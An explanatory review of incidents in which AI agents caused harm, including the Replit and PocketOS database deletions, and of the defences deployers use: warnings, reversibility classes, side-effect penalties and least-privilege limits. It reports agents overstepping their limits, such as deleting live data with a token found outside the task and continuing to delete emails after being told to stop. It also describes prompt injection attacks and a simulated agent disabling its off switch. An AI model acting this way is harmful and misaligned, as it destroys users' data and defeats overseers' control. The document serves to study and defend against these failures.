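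The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them, usually three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. In a replication of an incident at an Australian government health portal, the models used a browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of the 30 control sessions.

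Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications, but the five models caused harm in only 57 of them. The other successful replications used older or weaker models, allowed more turns, or restored details of the product. Failure to reproduce an incident does not show that the hazard is absent, because many reports leave out the conversation that led to the harmful step.

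Harm depended far more on the situation than on which of the five models was running. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. This is a strong reason to look for hazards before looking for a better model, though the choice of model can still matter in a particular case. In the Replit rebuild, the models overall wiped the records in about half of the sessions, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of its 66. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

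Simulations can misstate the risk of a finished product, so the researchers also ran ten of the destructive cases in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts turned off. Nine of the cases caused no harm in either product, but the tenth caused harm every time. It involved files whose contents were stored in iCloud, with only empty placeholders on the computer. The agents copied the placeholders, then deleted the originals. The same models had done about as well in the researchers' simpler test software, so the products' safeguards probably contributed little to the low number of harmful cases.

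### Warnings that name the hazard

In all 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent acted without first identifying the danger in its own text. In 64 of them, it had already read something that revealed the danger.

To find out what would help, the researchers took the 7 to 11 replications each model failed most often and changed one thing at a time. Some changes applied only to certain replications, such as those with a rule to restate or a safe alternative to offer.

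| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note of equal length that does not mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task does not mention it | 67–100% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A note after each tool output states the hazard | 58–82% |
| The task names the safe way | 17–60% |
| A note after each tool output states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

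From the last note, the agent learns, for example, that the tests will drop the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions with this note. An agent told only that the tests and the live site share a database has to work out why that matters, and it often does not.

Some agents take harmful steps even after a clear warning. In another experiment, the researchers stopped 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the model choose again at that point under different edits. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more, most often by removing the task's request for the step or revealing a hazard the agent had not seen. In 42 sessions, however, the model kept taking the harmful step despite a warning immediately before it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of those sessions.

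A warning also requires someone to know about the hazard in advance. The researchers knew because they had built it in, but a deployer has to find it, which is why an inventory is useful in practice.

### Defences that companies adopted afterwards

For 62 of the replications, the researchers added defences taken from the incident reports or from the companies' fixes. They then tried to bypass some of these defences using a different form of the same harmful action. The figures below are totals for all five models.

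| Defence | How it works | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions when the action changed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | Adds a rule, marks outside text as untrusted or has another model monitor actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools | Restricts destinations, credentials or spending | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation | A simulated user approves only what the task asked for | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
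| Data-flow tracking | Follows where data came from and restricts where it can go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The rows cover different replications, so small differences between rows mean little. The weakness of the tool checks is clearer. Many of them recognised a forbidden action by its form, so a check that scanned outgoing messages for account balances missed the same balances in an attached spreadsheet. Data-flow tracking worked better because it follows the data themselves.

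Confirmation has a perfect score partly because the simulated user never gets tired or distracted. It also came with a lower completion rate for one model, GPT-5.6-luna, which completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without.

Defences against prompt injection would have missed much of the harm, because cases without an attacker contain no planted instruction for a filter to find. Replications of incidents involving untrusted instructions produced harm in 0% to 28% of sessions, depending on the model, while replications without an attacker produced it in 20% to 31%. All five models caused harm more often without an attacker.

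### What people could see, stop and undo

ROGUE-AI focuses more on why an agent took a harmful step than on the people around it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 incidents from two public repositories to identify what broke down between the system and the people using or encountering it. It defines agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. The researchers classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and the other 242 as high autonomy, meaning the system took the lead.

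They identified 12 failure modes, and an incident could show several at once. The examples here are all from the high-autonomy group.

| Failure mode | Incidents (high autonomy) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **While the agent works** | | |
| Unclear role | 88 (25) | Customers took Cursor's support agent, which signed its replies "Sam", for a company representative |
| Unclear source of information | 224 (40) | Amazon created listings for independent shops from their websites without telling them |
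| Limited visibility | 38 (19) | A user could not see which files an agent was removing until about 15 years of family photographs had gone |
| Insufficient control | 81 (36) | Replit's agent changed a live system despite the freeze |
| Crossing the boundary of the task | 261 (91) | Asked to find cheap eggs, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen for about $31 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | |
| Undetected failure | 152 (38) | An access check written backwards reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed |
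| No time to intervene | 60 (54) | A coding agent deleted the company PocketOS's live database and backups in about nine seconds |
| Failed intervention or handover | 42 (17) | An agent went on deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop |
| No effective repair | 42 (20) | An agent removed a stranger from a gym waiting list and could not restore their place |
| **Over time** | | |
| Drifting behaviour | 56 (13) | An agent running a vending business gave away stock until the venture went broke |
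| Authority that spreads | 44 (28) | Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a two-person sign-off |
| Dependency | 54 (5) | A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes before a fatal crash |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but their consequences differed. Operator charged its user's card for the eggs. If its deployer had limited it to reporting what it found, it would have answered the same request with a list of shops. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is deployed, not on the model alone.

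Their evidence for this claim compares incidents involving different products over a decade, so it cannot isolate the effect of deployment. ROGUE-AI's controls give stronger support, at least for the environment's role, because they change one feature of the environment while the model and task stay the same. The claim also fits the Replit case, where Lemkin could not enforce the freeze through his instructions but recovered his data with a rollback feature outside the agent.

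Approval steps are part of the deployment too. In the incidents studied, the one operation that mattered sometimes had no approval step, and sometimes the agent acted with the authority of the person who was supposed to approve. A deployer therefore has to check where the approval step falls as well as whether there is one.

### What incident counts cannot show

Collections of incidents often mix events that caused a loss with demonstrations that a loss was possible. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in its catalogue of 487 records. It classes an event as realised harm only if a real party suffered the consequence, as happened in the Replit deletion. An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a crafted email could extract private data, counts as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

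Security disclosures and research demonstrations make up 285 of the registry's 487 records but only 5 of its 184 cases of realised harm. The other 202 records, which cover attacks in the wild and failures with no adversary, account for the remaining 179. Of the 92 failures with no adversary, 87 caused realised harm. By contrast, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used safety test that Kumar and colleagues compared with their registry, involve an attacker. An agent could pass every one of them without being tested on the kind of hazard that led to the failure of Replit's agent.

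None of these collections can give the probability that an agent will cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. ROGUE-AI's count of eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, or people may have used and written about them more. In the registry, the share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. This gap is weaker evidence against autonomy than it seems, because most of the assistant records come from security disclosures and demonstrations, which seldom involve realised harm for any type of system.

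Press coverage also skews the incident record. Journalists favour severe failures and familiar consumer products, and companies rarely publicise mistakes they caught in time. A few prolific sources can shift the figures. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources from their main group of records, the share of records showing realised harm rose from 24% to 40%. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge.

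Some reports also blame the agent for a person's mistake. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. ROGUE-AI excluded the case after finding that the broadcaster's own investigation had blamed human error. Other disputes are harder to settle. The Kiro outage took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, while press reports blamed the agent's decision to delete and recreate an environment. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need the agent's activity logs, the exact version of the system and details of its tools, which public databases seldom contain.

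But a deployer can often learn how to prevent similar harm without settling who was at fault in an incident. Both accounts of the Kiro outage give deployers reason to check whether an agent can use an engineer's permissions. Even the Swedish case, which should not be counted as an example of a harmful agent, might prompt a media company to check its backups.

### An inventory for a refund agent

ROGUE-AI describes an incident in five parts that translate well into an inventory entry: the task, the environment, the hazard, the action and the harm. In the Replit incident, the task was repairing a bug, the environment was an app under a code freeze, the hazard was that tests shared the live database, the action was running the tests, and the harm was the loss of customer records. The deployer then looks for the same hazard in its own systems. An engineer can find out whether anything the agent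 uses for testing connects to live data, whereas "Could our agent disobey us?" is almost impossible to answer.

Each entry should also record what staff could see, stop or undo, and whether the precedent involved actual harm or only a demonstration. Only 5 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents involved customer-facing agents, so a business that deploys one has to take most of its entries from other settings. It also has to work out a few itself, because some hazards will have no precedent.

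An invented online shop sells kitchen equipment to 50,000 customers. Its customer-service agent reads their emails, looks up orders, issues refunds to the original card, edits the customer database and sends replies. A typical refund is $40. No employee reviews an action before it takes effect, but staff receive a list of refunds the next morning. Someone examining the system might produce the following inventory.

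| Hazard | How an ordinary action causes harm | Who loses | What staff can see, stop or undo | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders show amounts in cents, but the refund tool expects dollars | The agent copies "4000" and refunds $4,000 instead of $40 | The shop | They see it the next morning and must ask the customer to return the money | Realised: the cryptocurrency transfer |
| The payment service sometimes times out after paying | The agent tries again and pays twice | The shop | Both payments appear on the morning list | None found; resembles failure escalation |
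| The refund tool has no upper limit | A persistent customer talks the agent into refunds that the policy does not allow | The shop | The list shows the amount but not the conversation | Realised: the vending business |
| Some customers share a name | The agent changes the wrong person's address, and a parcel goes to a stranger | Both customers | Nobody knows until one of them complains | Realised in other settings: wrong target |
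| The "test" database is the live one | The agent tries out an edit and overwrites real records | Customers and the shop | Staff can restore last night's backup but lose today's changes | Realised: Replit |
| The agent's database login can also delete tables | A clean-up command removes far more than one record | Customers and the shop | The deletion finishes before anyone can intervene | Realised: PocketOS |
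| The returns policy does not cover some cases | The agent invents a rule, and a customer acts on it | The customer | No one at the shop reads the replies | Realised: Cursor |
| Order notes contain text that customers wrote | The agent treats a note as an instruction and sends out private data | Other customers | Staff cannot recall an email | Mostly demonstrated: prompt injection |
| The software shortens long conversations | A manager's rule to propose large refunds without issuing them drops out | The shop | Staff see the refund but not the missing rule | Realised: the deleted emails |
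| Customer records keep no earlier versions | A mistaken edit replaces the only correct address or telephone number | The customer | Staff have to ask the customer again | Realised in other settings: destroyed recovery paths |

A warning can reuse the wording of an entry. For the first row, the order system could add: "These amounts are in cents. The refund tool takes dollars, so copying this number pays the customer 100 times too much." ROGUE-AI's results suggest that much of the warning's effect would come from the second sentence. Making both tools use cents would be better still, because the shop would then not depend on the agent heeding the warning.

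## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how bad they could be

After listing the hazards of its refund agent, the kitchen shop still has to decide how much freedom to give the agent with each tool. That decision depends mainly on whether anyone can undo an action and how much damage it could do. The two are easy to confuse, so it helps to rate them separately.

### Five classes of reversibility

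In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The examples below come from tools they tested for databases and for Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their files.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Show the changes waiting to go into the next saved version | Act alone |
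| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded prior state that the agent can rewrite and no outsider has seen change | Save a new version in a local Git repository | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | Create a database table, which the agent can remove but which may leave a small trace | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
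| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clear a programmer's selection of changes for the next version | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Run a command that can overwrite any record in a database | Never act alone |

Changes to access rights, passwords, physical equipment or the availability of a service also belong in R3. Each class is based on the call succeeding as requested, so it does not cover tool malfunctions. When a call has several effects, its class depends on the effect that is hardest to undo.

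An agent can restore the exact prior state only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Because of these conditions, the same command can fall into different classes in different places. Deleting the folder "old_runs" from the laboratory's server is restorable if the agent can copy it back from a backup, hard to recover if only the IT department can open the backup, and irreversible if there is no backup.

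The condition about outsiders is easy to overlook because software often offers an undo button for things that other people have already seen. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a sender who withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, which does not reverse what the supplier did. For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. An undo command can also do damage. In their experiments with files, Git and a database, restoring the old state sometimes erased later work.

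### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They classified 333 tools as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. By this classification, more than half of the tools that change anything are irreversible, and few are restorable.

Each tool starts in the class of its most damaging use, and narrow rules can lower the class for particular inputs. These rules need to recognise a safe form of the call, because checking for dangerous words is not enough. For instance, a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. The system treats any tool it does not recognise as R4.

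Tools can also carry hints about their behavior. The Model Context Protocol provides four, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool interacts with outside entities. The project explains that software should assume the worst about a tool without hints and should distrust hints from unknown servers, since a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools and found that the hints were widely used but too coarse to show, for example, whether the caller can compensate for an effect.

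Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their five classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison. The hints gave a higher class than the registry for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. If a deployer required approval from R2 upwards, relying on the hints would exempt 20 tools that the registry puts at R2 or above, and require approval for 41 that it puts below R2.

Neither set of labels is a reliable standard for judging the other. The registry is a draft made with AI assistance, and its only reviewer was Sufi, who mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of Sufi's 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Agreement was lowest for the restorable class, where Sufi left 1 of the 31 tools, moved 15 to R2 and put the other 15 in R3 or R4. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might notice a change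 and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

R1 lets an agent change something first and tell people afterwards, so a deployer should grant it only after restoring the relevant data on its own system. Wrong labels can make software fail that otherwise works. In tests of *Atomix* (2026), a system that controls when agents' tool calls take effect, no irreversible action slipped through when the labels were right, but 17 slipped through in 200 trials when the researchers deliberately mislabeled actions.

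### What the classes would have caught

To see whether the classes help in practice, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public test suites. They worked out which tool calls each of several rules would have paused for approval. Prompt injection attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the result to a particular action.

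Their main rule combines the classes with a record of what the agent has read. Once an agent has read any data, every call that could send data out counts as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list.

| When the rule asks for approval | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| For high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| For anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
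| By reversibility class, tracking what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The main rule paused every attack action in the sample, with only nine more requests than the simple rule about writing. It caught 11 more attack actions than the simple rule, but only because it treats a web visit as a possible leak. An agent can give data away by opening a page, because the page's address can contain the data. A deployer could probably get much of the benefit without the five classes, by adding web visits to a read/write rule.

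The main rule would also produce too many requests, interrupting 651 of the 770 attack-free runs that originally succeeded. The replay cannot show how much harm the rule would prevent, because nobody approved or refused the requests.

### Searching for a way back

A fixed label cannot take account of what is in the database when the agent acts. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for a way to undo each change before allowing it. A person first writes down which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and at what loss. When the agent proposes a change, the program searches these entries for a sequence of undo steps, checks any conditions against the current data and scores the sequence by its weakest step:

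$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

Here $\pi$ is the sequence, $u$ is a step in it and $\phi$ is a reversibility score from 0 to 1. The score of a step depends on how it undoes the change:

| Relation | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | $w$ |
| The action can reverse itself if a condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates, with some loss | $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$ |
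| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight $w$ is the person's confidence in the entry, and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the size of the loss. POLAR rejects any change that scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent tries to change a flight, and the airline can change it back for a fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81 and the change goes ahead. If the loss is 0.2 instead, the score drops to 0.72 and POLAR rejects the change.

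Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the stronger models tended to do worse. On retail tasks, the score of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The calls that POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for but which the entries classed as having outside effects.

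The airline gains may owe little to the search. In a separate test with one small model, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline had none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Stopping a weak model from making changes seems to have helped about as much as the full version did. Task scores do not measure prevented harm, and POLAR never carries out the undo steps to check that they work. Its main advantage for now is that a reviewer can see which entry led to a refusal and correct it.

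### Why better planning is not enough

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) considers what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. It divides actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those that are irreversible.

Suppose an agent is organising an indoor dinner when the user decides to have an outdoor barbecue instead. The agent can easily abandon its restaurant searches and delete a draft menu. If it has booked a room, cancelling will cost a fee. If it has paid a non-refundable deposit, it cannot recover the money.

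Their central proposition generalises this. Once an agent has taken a compensable step that conflicts with the new request, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating for it. If the step was irreversible, no algorithm can satisfy the new request in full. This follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so the proposition adds little to what "irreversible" already means. It also applies only once the agent has acted, so a better planner can still foresee the conflict, ask first or leave the deposit until last.

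The argument is still useful because it shows why deployers cannot count on a smarter model to repair mistakes. Zhai and colleagues conclude that developers have to change the tools and workflow, and can do so by adding ways to compensate for mistakes, making actions reversible by default and postponing irreversible steps.

### Earlier work on side effects

The idea of making software avoid irreversible changes predates language-model agents. It comes partly from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the agent loses no reward by knocking over a vase in its way. Listing everything it must not break is impractical, so researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects.

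Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a multiple of this quantity from the reward:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max\big(0,\;r(b,x)-r(c,x)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the current state of the world, and $b$ is the baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The sum runs over all $n$ possible states $x$, and $r(b,x)$ measures how easily the agent could get from $b$ to $x$. The formula averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach, ignoring any that have become easier. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach. An agent making an omelette will still break eggs if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

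The baseline against which an agent's actions are compared matters here, as it does in defining harm. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to take sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt before a diner can eat it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, as it would have in that world. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

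Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses this penalty:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent receives $N$ extra goals that it is not pursuing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well it could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty is therefore the total change in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The agent then maximises its ordinary reward $R$ minus a scaled version of the penalty:

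$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch keeps more options open but becomes harder to correct.

In small simulated worlds, the method prevented several side effects with as few as five extra goals, even though those goals were random. The basic version still disabled its off switch in one test because it considered effects only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. Turner and colleagues proposed comparing longer sequences of events.

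Krakovna later worked on a measure based on an agent's ability to carry out future tasks, which she discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replaced the extra goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusted $\lambda$ automatically, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones. In a modified programming test, weaker overseers constrained a stronger model that the researchers had set up to misbehave.

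### Why reversibility is not severity

A simple penalty for irreversibility is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so Krakovna and colleagues averaged over states instead. But someone still has to judge how much each loss matters, because their average gives every state equal weight and would count breaking a hundred cheap vases as worse than breaking one irreplaceable one.

Whether an action can be undone does not determine how severe it is. An agent that switches off a hospital's patient alarms for ten minutes can restore every setting exactly, but a patient may die in the meantime. An email confirming that a message has arrived cannot be recalled, but it is usually harmless. Waghmare and Sufi state that their classes do not replace an assessment of severity. Severity alone was also a weak test in their replay, where that rule made the fewest requests but missed 20 of the 29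 attack actions.

The shop can rate the severity of each call by its worst plausible effect on the listed protected interests, including losses to people who never dealt with the agent. It might rate a loss of up to $100 or a brief inconvenience to one person as minor. A larger loss or a breach of one person's privacy would be serious, and a risk of injury or losses to many customers would be severe. The grid below sorts ten of the agent's possible actions.

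| | Minor | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | Look up an order | – | – |
| **R1, restorable** | Add a staff-only tag to an order | – | Clear a safety-recall flag from a customer's record |
| **R2, compensable** | Add $5 of store credit | – | – |
| **R3, hard to recover** | Refund $40; replace a telephone number | Refund $4,000 | – |
| **R4, irreversible** | Confirm that an email has arrived | Email one customer's order history to another | Delete the customer table |

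Issuing a refund or replacing a customer's telephone number is hard to undo because staff have to contact the customer. Deleting the customer table counts as irreversible despite the nightly backup, because any changes made since the last backup would be lost.

The shop's recall flag is like the hospital alarm. Suppose the flag marks customers who bought a pressure cooker with a faulty lid, and the agent clears it from the wrong customer's record. The agent can restore the flag in a second, but if the shop sends its recall warnings before then, that customer won't get one and may be burned.

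Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy would handle two of these actions badly. It would let the agent clear the recall flag and mention it afterwards, but would require a person to approve every confirmation email. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) has a similar problem with refunds, which it groups with deletions and sent emails as destructive actions that always need the user's confirmation. That may suit an assistant working for one person, but a shop that confirmed every $40 refund would gain little from having an agent. It makes more sense for the shop to let the agent issue small refunds without approval and to require approval for clearing a recall flag.

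An action's place in the grid can change when the shop changes its tools. If the software saves the old telephone number before each edit and lets the agent put it back, the edit becomes restorable. If the refund tool rejects anything above $100, the agent can no longer issue a $4,000 refund in a single call.

However, the grid rates only one call at a time. A thousand mistaken refunds of $40 would cost the shop $40,000. Looking up an order is harmless in itself, but it gives the agent information that it could later email to the wrong person.

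## Limiting what the agent can reach

The kitchen shop could tell its agent never to refund more than $100, but the model might overlook the rule, misread the amount or give in to a persuasive customer. An action limit is a restriction in the surrounding software, such as a narrow permission or a spending cap, that holds whatever the model outputs.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

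To do this, the agent looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume holding the live database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so the request deleted them too. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited running destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

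The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. At the end of Crane's account, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest. Railway was able to recover the data because it also keeps off-site backups for disasters. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that PocketOS had its data back two days later.

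Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, but Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, lists tokens tied to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that customers could not easily tell which to choose. A token tied to the staging environment would have protected the live volume. However, these tokens restrict where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab mentions none limited to one kind of operation, such as editing domains. If PocketOS needed to change domains on its live service, even the narrowest suitable token might have allowed the holder to delete the database.

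Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions through its API were immediate. A Railway employee confirmed this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a volume another customer had lost on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to API deletions and to backups.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is to give a person or program only the access its task needs. Security engineers have recommended it since the 1970s, but few organisations achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud accounts in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had more access than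 they needed.

A coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository needs two read-only tools. If the user signs in with an older type of token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can open. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this, but the user may next ask the agent to fix a bug, which requires write permission.

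Deployers cannot count on an agent to avoid using powers it does not need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. All six tools could do the job, but three had broader powers than necessary. Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks. Temporary errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in another 35 after trying two narrower tools. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, and one model chose broad tools more often afterwards.

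More direct measures work better. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that stating each tool's privilege in its description cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to stay within the authority each task required, which reduced violations from 4.56% to 0.79%. Because an agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have, both papers recommend using these measures in addition to enforced limits.

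### Where each limit applies

| Limit | What enforces it | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | The service that accepts it | Operations and records outside its scope | Mistakes within its scope; other credentials the agent finds |
| Separate test and live systems | Separate databases and logins | Tests and clean-ups that would reach live data | Mistakes in work on the live system |
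| Sandbox | The operating system or a virtual machine | Access to files and websites outside an approved set | Damage inside the approved set; tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Spending cap | The payment service or a program in front of it | One huge payment or a large total | Wrong payments below the cap |
| Rate limit | The service that receives the calls | Rapid repetition, such as a loop that keeps sending an email | A single disastrous call |
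| Allowlist of recipients | The mail or payment system | Messages or money going to strangers | The wrong content going to an approved recipient |
| Time-limited access | The service that issues credentials | Use of old or forgotten credentials | Anything the agent does before the access expires |

Several of these measures would not have helped PocketOS. A rate limit would not have slowed the agent, because it made only one call, and the deletion took nine seconds, which is shorter than any useful time limit. The separate staging environment did not help because the token worked in both staging and production. A narrower token or a sandbox could have stopped the deletion.

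*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) includes a strict sandbox configuration for a coding agent. The agent can write to only one folder and cannot read the user's home directory, connect to any website or run commands outside the sandbox. If the sandbox is unavailable, the software stops. Under such rules, PocketOS's agent could not have contacted Railway, even with the token. However, many coding tasks need some internet access, for example to download a software library. Sandboxes also have gaps. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) points out that one vendor's sandbox covers shell commands, while the agent's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, so a deployer has to configure both.

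Spending caps need similar care. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that checks each tool call against rules kept outside the agent's code (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An example rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but it permits only amounts below $500. More seriously, it would allow a hundred refunds of $499, because a rule can use only the caller's identity and the inputs of the current call. To cap total refunds, the payment service or another program has to keep a running total of the amount refunded.

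Time-limited access has a subtler weakness, which is that an agent still has the information it read after its permission to read has expired. Parkinson and colleagues address this in a proposed system that lends an agent extra permissions for a limited time and charges them to a budget. The charge increases with the power of the permission. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. It also increases as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

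$$s=\frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the combination that the agent has held at any point in the session. One such combination is exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. An agent that has had one of these pays 1.5 times the base charge, and one that has had two pays 3 times. The system refuses the third at any price, even if the earlier permissions have expired. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the proposal, but a deployer can apply the rule about combinations without the pricing.

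### How much limits help in a database

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured the damage that mistaken commands do under different permissions and backup arrangements. They built a synthetic shop with live and staging data and marked every fiftieth live record as protected. They counted a permanent loss when a command destroyed or altered protected records, the task did not require it, and the database's own recovery tools could not restore them.

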